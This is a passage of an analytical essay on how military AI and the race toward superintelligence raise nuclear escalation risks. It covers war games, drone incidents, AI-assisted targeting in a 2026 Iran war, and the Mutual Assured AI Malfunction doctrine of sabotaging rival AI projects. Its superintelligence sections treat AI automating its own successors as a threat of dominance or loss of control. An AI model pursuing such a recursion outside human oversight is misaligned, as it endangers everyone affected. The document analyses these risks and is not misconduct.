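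If each side's systems answer any attack with 80% of the force they received, an exchange that begins at 100 units falls to about 11 after ten replies. At 120%, it grows to about 620. Leaders have ten days to notice the problem and change the orders if there is one reply a day, but only ten minutes if there is one a minute. The exchange grows because of the rule the software follows, and the speed of the replies affects whether anyone can correct that rule in time.

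Laird gives reason to expect that some military software will follow bad rules and misread an enemy's signals. An enemy that reduces its attacks may be signalling restraint or making room for talks, but software programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack harder. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike.

The third danger comes from systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, such as early-warning radars, air defences and command networks. In a 2018 study for the Carnegie Endowment, James Acton called such systems "entangled" and found that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on them in a conventional war. The attacks would be meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations, but the enemy could not be sure of that.

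Laird imagines a war in the Baltics in about 2030, in which NATO is trying to drive out a Russian invasion force. NATO attacks air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad with swarms, large groups of cheap drones that coordinate their own movements. NATO considers this a normal part of a conventional campaign, but Russian leaders might see it as the start of an attack on the networks their nuclear forces depend on, and consider using nuclear weapons while they still can. Laird is an American analyst inferring how Russian leaders would think, but points out that Moscow already views American precision weapons this way.

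In the first-strike model, such an attack raises q because it looks like the opening of a nuclear strike. It also raises S because a half-blind state would fare worse if the nuclear strike came. Speed probably makes leaders more likely to misread the attack this way. If their country loses 20 radars over three weeks, they can compare the losses with the movement of the front and work out a conventional reason for them. They can't do that when all 20 are lost within an hour, because there is no front line yet, and a disarming strike might begin the same way.

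### RAND's war game

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, tested some of these ideas in a war game. Wong said in an interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (RAND, 2020), that the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons.

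In December 2020, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published an account of the moves. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. The United States and Japan then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

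China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this and did not know how to interpret it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. After China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, the United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.

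These were the first deaths in the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets near the Senkakus. The fleets suffered some damage and casualties despite their missile defences and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The game ended without anyone using nuclear weapons. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

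RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves suggests that two other factors, both named by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, mattered at least as much. The Americans could not understand what the destroyer was for, so they missed whatever China hoped to signal with such a small blockade. China could also sink a cargo ship and shoot down aircraft without killing anyone, which made those steps seem low-risk. Slower machines would not obviously have helped with either problem.

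The researchers also compared how the two sides had organised their forces. The Americans and Japanese left most decisions to people and sent mainly machines into the field. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews on its ships and submarines. The researchers considered the American and Japanese approach less likely to lead to escalation, because people can stop to think and the loss of a machine is easier to accept. Under China's approach, decisions are fast and hard to read, and the deaths of crew members create pressure for revenge. But the allies' more cautious arrangement let China decide when to escalate, while they could only react. A government that expected to lose because of this might give its machines more authority in the next war.

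Some other findings complicate the advice to send machines instead of people. Crewed forces may deter attacks better, presumably because an enemy that kills their crews can expect a strong response. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show commitment, much like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The switch makes a mistake more likely when both sides are most nervous.

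One game cannot show how often any of this would happen. The outcome depended on who was playing, and no second group played the same crisis without autonomous weapons, so the players might have reached a missile exchange anyway. Neither China nor the United States had such forces on a large scale in 2020, so the game also depended on guesses about how the machines would behave. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* doubts that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals will change how much risk of escalation they perceive, though it too warns of the danger of blinding an adversary.

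RAND's recommendations hold up better than its forecast. One recommendation was to evaluate how escalatory each new system and way of fighting is before using it in a crisis. Paragraph 14 of the Pathways to Action leaves out a similar question.

### When a drone is lost and nobody dies

Wong had wondered before the game whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. The game came close to this until China lost the submarine, which Wong said "really raised the temperature". Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has studied this possibility more systematically and argues that drones can restrain escalation.

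For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg ran seven short games with 28 players who had military experience. Each team of three to five people acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned the teams to two versions, which differed only in the type of aircraft and whether anyone died. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

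| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |

The teams that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, a show of force or flights further from the border. One team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other teams were angrier but still chose their targets carefully. One settled on striking a single missile site after one officer argued for destroying a whole company of them and another for holding fire.

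Seven games are few, but chance alone would rarely produce this result. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that they were the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued, so the difference does not depend entirely on somebody dying.

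Two real cases fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," President Donald Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States replied with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the lack of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a wider war.

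In the 2019 case, the United States came closer to retaliating than this suggests. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites with ten minutes to go, because a general expected 150 deaths, which would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The drone's lack of a crew did matter, but only after the president had time to ask how many people the strikes would kill. An automated response would not have included that question unless somebody had programmed an equivalent.

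The loss of a crew does not always lead to strikes, either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

Drones could also make clashes more common. States fly them on missions they consider too risky for a crew, and in another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than a crewed aircraft. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to military strikes half the time, and the loss of a drone only a tenth of the time. If rivals shoot down drones more than five times as often as they would shoot down crewed aircraft, drones would lead to more strikes overall.

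Restraint might also weaken over time. The drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and one threatened force if Katunia did it again. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later book, which describes drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder". These give a government more ways to respond without going to war, but also more ways to begin escalating.

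Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who ran a war game on uncrewed craft for CNAS, found existing agreements on encounters at sea and in the air inadequate or inapplicable to such craft, according to Breaking Defense. Some require precautions that an uncrewed ship cannot take, such as posting a lookout day and night, and others cover only crewed craft. Two navies could therefore disagree about whether ramming a drone boat was an attack or a nuisance.

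Lin-Greenberg's games contradict RAND's game less than they first seem to. The lost drones had remote pilots, so the games did not test autonomous decisions or machine speed. The players also responded to a single scripted incident instead of a live opponent. Both studies suggest that governments tolerate the loss of machines much better than the loss of people. RAND's game shows how that tolerance could lead two sides step by step into a fight in which people die.

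### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, used drones against each other in large numbers. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May with missiles and aircraft. Over the following days both countries sent drones across the border. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night, and that its own forces had struck Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. On 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases with missiles and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. They agreed to a ceasefire the same day. Perry World House describes the fighting as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers that escalated quickly to strikes deep inside Pakistan.

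This gives some support to Lin-Greenberg's argument. Each government could shoot down dozens of drones and announce a success without killing anyone, and neither treated the drones as a reason to use nuclear weapons. But the effect of the drones cannot be isolated, because missiles and bombs had already killed people on the first night.

It also supports part of RAND's warning. The drones did not stop the fighting from escalating to missile attacks on air bases within a few days. They may have delayed that step by giving both governments a less drastic option. They may equally have made it easier, since an air force that has located and damaged the enemy's radars can attack bases more safely. Attacking radars also raises the problem of entangled targets, because a nuclear power that loses its air defences has to wonder what the attacker plans next.

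However, the fighting is very limited evidence about machine speed, because people made the important decisions over four days. Senior officers from the two armies arranged the ceasefire by telephone, which they might not have had time to do if the same steps had taken four hours.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is better evidence about speed, though of a different kind. Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, brings together intelligence for people who choose targets. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).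 Scharre and Depp likewise describe the use of AI in Iran as support for intelligence analysis and planning.

In these descriptions, software sped up the work that comes before a strike, but no weapons chose their own targets. A pledge of human control would probably have allowed all of it. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed two hours to check each target properly, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, or about 170 people each working a 12-hour shift. Somebody has to do this work, but militaries prepare many of their targets before a war starts, so they can spread it over months or years.

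### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. By March, a Pentagon inquiry was pointing to an American missile, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be the cause. American forces had apparently mistaken the site for a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

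The role of AI in the school strike is still in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error rather than new technology. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings, but its headline overstates them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

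These accounts are compatible. An old database entry could have been wrong for human reasons, Maven could have passed it on, and an officer could have approved it. There is better evidence on why nobody caught the error, which is what matters for escalation. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to recheck the old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also describes technical failures in the military's target databases, whose replacement was running late.

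An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years. If so, the pace of the first day did not create the error, and slower software would not have removed it. The pace only made it harder to stop and check. Alerts warned people that the information might be wrong, as advocates of human control want software to do, but those in charge apparently decided they could not wait.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help, because software can quickly compare a thousand targets with public maps, and a map might well have shown a school. But the software would send doubtful cases to a person, who could dismiss them for the same reason as before. Requiring flagged targets to stay off the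 list until somebody clears them would be slower but probably safer.

In a war with a nuclear power, a mislabelled target might be a missile base. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and an out-of-date target list might record a nuclear unit as a conventional one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a day's 1,000 targets are mislabelled, and that each of these ten has a 1% chance of being part of the enemy's nuclear forces. The chance of hitting at least one nuclear site by mistake is then about 10% on the first day and about 40% over five days. At 100 targets a day, the first-day chance would be about 1%. At the same error rate, the faster campaign is likely to make its first such mistake much sooner, when the two governments have had less time to work out what kind of war they are in.

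### What rivals may conclude about the first day

Chinese and Russian planners will certainly have studied the campaign, but their conclusions have to be inferred here from fears they had before the war. Acton reported in 2018 that both countries increasingly feared a non-nuclear first strike by the United States on their nuclear forces, partly because they doubted that a threat of nuclear retaliation would be believable.

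The war gives them some reason to worry more. An attacker that can prepare and hit 1,000 targets in a day could hit most of a rival's known command posts, radars, air bases and missile garrisons before the rival's leaders had met twice. It could do this without nuclear weapons, and so without breaking the norm against nuclear use that might otherwise restrain it.

But Iran is a poor model for Russia or China. It had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and its air defences were much weaker. The number of targets is also misleading, because listing fixed sites faster does not help to find mobile missiles and submarines. Software still struggles with hidden vehicles. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified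 objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Current software is probably much better, but a planner in Beijing could still reasonably trust nets and tunnels more than air defences. Even Iran's fixed nuclear facilities had survived the effort to destroy them as of the latest assessment by Perry World House.

The most natural conclusion is that a country should disperse its forces. Suppose it has 40 mobile launchers, 30 in garrisons and 10 hidden in the countryside. If a first-day attack destroyed every launcher in a garrison and a fifth of the hidden ones, eight would survive. If the country had hidden 20 more beforehand, 24 would survive. In a slow campaign, most of the crews could drive away after the first bombs fell, but in a fast one they have to leave during the crisis before the war, when the rival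 is watching for signs of an attack.

A Pentagon-commissioned simulation of a war over Japanese islands, run by the Long Term Strategy Group (2014) with human players and no AI, shows how this can go wrong. The Chinese side moved its missiles to protect them. The American side took the move as a signal of resolve and sent submarines to sea. Neither step was unreasonable. A country could avoid the problem by always keeping more launchers hidden, so that it wouldn't need to move them suddenly in a crisis, but this is expensive and wears out crews and vehicles.

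Early launch would protect a country much less well against the kind of attack Iran suffered. Launch on warning depends on satellites and radars detecting ballistic missiles in time. Tomahawk cruise missiles, the type that reportedly hit Minab, fly low and produce a much smaller flash at launch, so the first warning might be an explosion. A government that wanted to fire its missiles before losing them would have to do so when its radars began to fail, or even earlier, on suspicion. Either way, it would be starting a nuclear war in response to an attack that had so far been conventional. Most leaders would probably find this too reckless in most crises, but they would be more likely to consider it if they believed the rest of their force would be destroyed that day.

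Leaders delegate launch authority if they expect the first hours of a war to kill them or cut them off. A fast conventional campaign makes this delegation more dangerous because such campaigns normally begin with attacks on communications. If officers may launch once they lose contact with the capital, an attack meant only to confuse the enemy's army could give control of the enemy's nuclear weapons to people who know very little about what is happening. Perimeter reduces this risk by requiring evidence of nuclear explosions, but that requirement would not help a state that expected conventional weapons to destroy its missiles.

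In his commentary for RAND, Laird predicted that Russia would choose none of these as its main response to American autonomous weapons. He expected it to rely more on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles rather than try to match the American weapons, partly because it could not afford to match them. That would make a Russian defeat in a conventional war more dangerous for everyone, regardless of what happened to the launchers on the first day.

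An attacking air force could also help by leaving certain early-warning radars and nuclear command links off its target list and accepting that it might lose more aircraft as a result. Its commanders would need to decide this in peacetime, tell the other side in advance, and keep an up-to-date list of those radars.

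## Attacking a rival's AI project before it succeeds

A government might feel threatened by a foreign company that is only training a new AI model. If the government expects the model to give another country a decisive military advantage within a year or two, it may want to wreck the project while it still can. It could hack the project or bomb the data centres where the model is being trained.

Such an attack would be preventive, not pre-emptive. Leaders considering pre-emption in a crisis have minutes or hours to judge whether an attack is coming. Prevention may allow them months, but they have to forecast what a technology will be able to do and how its owner will use it. Good relations don't remove the problem, because the owner can't make a binding promise about a power it doesn't have yet. In the first-strike model, the project raises N, the expected cost of continued peace.

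Suppose domination by a rival would do a state 80 units of harm, and a general war 100. The state's leaders see a 50% chance that the rival's AI project will lead to domination, and a 50% chance that sabotage would prevent this. Sabotage then prevents 20 units of harm on average (0.5 × 0.5 × 80), so it is worth attempting if the chance of its starting a war is below 20%. If the leaders put the chance of domination at 5% instead, that limit falls to 2%.

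Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than what it can do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that shape this risk. Drawing on RAND's work, the newsletter Import AI asks whether it is wise to persuade leaders to believe in powerful AI if those who do are more likely to attack.

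On present evidence, it is premature to believe that AI will soon expose every submarine and missile launcher. But planners distrust such judgements because AI can advance suddenly, as an example from Generous and colleagues shows. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI program AlphaFold achieved by 2020.

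### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for an international moratorium on advanced AI. He wrote in *Time* that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a theory of deterrence between great powers based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

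The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might dominate all others, and any state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. Sabotage would be fairly easy because the most advanced AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury. If every state expects sabotage, none should make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

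The proposed attacks escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It would then turn to open cyberattacks, for example on power supplies, followed by physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at any step, and the attacker could find out whether a mild measure was enough.

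For the arrangement to be stable, states would have to tell each other which projects they would attack and how. They would also need to distinguish those projects from data centres that only run chatbots. They should leave large data centres unfortified and build them far from cities, so that an attack need not kill many people. Eventually they might allow inspections by AI programs, which would stay on site and report only whether a forbidden project was under way.

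The claim that this deterrence already exists is hard to accept. MIRI asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody had observed threats or sabotage against AI projects. Covert sabotage might escape notice, but a threat has to reach its target to deter anyone. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also report that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research completely, which is the step that, according to the theory, states will be afraid to take.

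### What a racing state has to lose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to argue against racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people. In the usual argument for racing, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They cut the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely. They also cut the payoff from racing alone to 3, because a lead might not bring dominance if it is small or if rivals steal the model.

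| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. A credible threat of sabotage could change that, because a state that held back would no longer be helpless. If sabotage returned both sides to 3 more than a third of the time, with no risk of war, holding back would be worth more than 1 even against a racing rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the numbers, but the result shows that sabotage can weaken the case for racing even if it sometimes fails.

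The threat of sabotage might still fail to deter a state determined to race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. By trying, it therefore risks only the money and time it spends. If a project costs 5 units and success is worth 80, even a 10% chance of escaping sabotage makes it worth trying, because the average gain of 8 exceeds the cost.

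Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would be expensive and would slow it down. They add that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal hostile intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. They are right that these consequences would make continuing the project less attractive. But the stronger measures would have to hurt the state beyond the loss of the project, and MIRI considers threats of that kind much more likely to lead to escalation.

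### Seeing the red line in time

The main red line Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. MIRI objects that this line is too close to the danger and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less.

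AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives examples of how a state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm, because satellites can't photograph one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that took far less money and equipment to build than its American competitors.

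Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be precise. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, whereas a company could hand over its research to AI without any outsider noticing, so rivals would be unsure both where the line was and whether anyone had crossed it.

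If AI does half of all research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, as long as nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, holds it back. The last steps towards full automation may therefore be the hardest for a rival to monitor, because going from 90% to 99% might look like a minor change in staffing but would add far more speed than all the automation before it.

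Analysts also disagree about how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between its start and superintelligence, while Arnold worries about a breakthrough within days. Even months could be too short to work through the escalation ladder. If a state spent two months on each of four steps, acting and then watching the result, it would need eight months. If the recursion took only six, the state's leaders would be tempted to skip the mild steps and start with missiles.

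### Timing after the progress of 2026

By October 2026, AI agents were doing much of the engineering behind new AI, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* described as arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. The red line that Hendrycks and colleagues drew in 2025 is therefore much closer, and developers are approaching it gradually, as MIRI feared they would.

Faster progress also makes a lead of the same length more threatening. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted in 2025 that one country would pull far ahead, since China was only about six months behind the United States. A rival might tolerate that gap at the 2025 pace. If research went ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at that pace.

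*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that many policymakers will continue to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It calls it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, and reports little sign so far that China is determined to race. But clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could change minds quickly, and President Trump has already declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the earlier example, leaders who raised their estimate of the chance of domination from 5% to 50% would accept ten times the risk of war. They might do so before anyone had agreed on red lines or built the means to verify compliance.

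### Whether sabotage would work

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can undo much of the damage if a rival corrupts a run. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In war games that MIRI's David Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect real sabotage to have much the same effect, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers manage without giant data centres.

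A delay can still be valuable. If a country is six months behind, disrupting its rival's project for six months closes the gap. But if the rival retaliates in kind, both are delayed and the gap returns. Delaying a project by five years, at six months per attack, would take ten attacks. If each had a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%.

A government that protects its AI models from theft could push a rival to escalate from hacking to missile strikes. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level 2 or 3, well short of what would stop a determined state. If companies reached level 5, perhaps with AI's help, hacking might no longer work and a worried rival would have only missiles left.

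### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war in Iran provides one real case of attacks on data centres. On 1 March 2026, drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud service, and that the Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

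The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that serve Amazon's region in the Emirates. They damaged buildings and cut power, and some equipment got wet when fire-suppression systems went off. Customers lost access to banking, payments and food delivery. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's warning that recovery would be "prolonged", and services were still disrupted ten days later.

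Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted Amazon's site in Bahrain because it handled work for the US military, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence project. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

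The case supports Hendrycks and colleagues on one point, that a state can disrupt large data centres with fairly cheap weapons. It offers little evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to such an attack in peacetime, because the United States and Iran were already at war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that past sabotage has also mostly happened during wars, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China.

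The strikes also show how easily a government could mistake an attack on AI for a broader attack. The same company, and sometimes the same building, may serve a bank, a chatbot and an army. If a country's payment systems and military software failed on the same morning, its leaders would have little reason to assume that the attacker only wanted to delay a training run. This is a good reason to put the most advanced AI in separate, remote data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, although doing so would also make the targets easier to find.

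### A licence for preventive war

Wildeford and Delaney think the danger of escalation could deter sabotage. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney also argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and its source is clear, which might not be true of sabotage.

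Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so nobody has to know who carried out an attack. A developer may fear sabotage without knowing where it will come from. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to serve as warnings, and a government can hardly heed a warning if it doesn't know who sent it, and may blame the wrong country.

Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack its AI project and so attacks first. This resembles Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, in which the householder who shoots first stops the burglar from shooting back. But a state that bombs its rival's data centres does little to protect its own, because the rival still has its missiles and most of its hackers. The spiral would be much more dangerous if AI had become the rival's main weapon, because destroying the data centres would then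 disarm the rival.

The more serious worry is that the doctrine makes preventive war easier to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They call such sabotage pre-emption because the threat to survival would be imminent. But a rival could be close to having the capability without having decided to use it. On that reasoning, a government that feared a technology enough could call almost any preventive attack pre-emptive.

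In September 2025, proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is discouraging, because five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which, unlike China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race would create. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models, with or without a MAIM doctrine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether racing or mutual sabotage carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They think deterrence might gain time and that international cooperation is essential.

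### Earlier limits and tougher projects

MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Factories and data centres are easier to monitor than research. But under this red line, states would give up, or at least postpone, many useful kinds of AI along with the dangerous ones.

Other proposals would reduce what an attacker can gain. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the whole American AI industry more resilient, an idea taken from the measures that stabilised the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance.

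Protecting AI projects contradicts MAIM, which needs them to stay vulnerable. Which approach is better depends on what the AI would be used for. If a country mainly needed it to withstand hacking and keep its economy running, protecting it would be like protecting missiles for retaliation, which reduces the incentive to strike first. Unfortunately, the same model might also be able to disarm other countries, and protecting it would then be more like building a missile defence so that the country could attack and block the retaliation.

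### Guarantees built into chips

A country might reassure its rivals if it could prove what its AI chips were doing. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a device that would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. This processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules and could issue proof that the chip had followed them. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself. Aarne and Petrie list guarantees about the balance of power and national sovereignty among the device's possible uses.

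A promise not to threaten another state's nuclear deterrent would be hard to put into such rules. A processor can count calculations and limit the size of a training run, but it can't easily detect whether a model that reads satellite images could also find missile launchers. Negotiators would probably have to limit computing power instead and guess how much military capability it would provide. As DeepSeek's model showed, better algorithms can make that guess out of date.

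Each country would also have to trust a device that a rival may have helped to design. Aarne and Petrie mention old suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. Rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each bloc could supply its own checking processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from, say, 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

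Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheat had doctored 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 doctored devices and about 10% with 100. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret project that needed many thousands of chips, but it would do almost nothing to stop a spy from using one doctored device to copy a powerful model.

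In April 2025 the complete device was still a proposal. Engineers already had security chips and open-source designs to build on, but Aarne and Petrie thought commercial products would often be too insecure for agreements between rivals. The sealed enclosure was a particular weakness, because engineers can check a processor's logic mathematically but can't prove in a similar way that a casing will resist attack. States would also have to track the powerful chips already in use, which lack the device. Aarne and Petrie expected that a basic version could spread fairly quickly but a highly reliable one would take longer. If AI keeps advancing at its 2026 pace, governments may have to rely on the basic version during the years when they trust each other least.

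## Why diplomacy has gone no further, and what has been proposed

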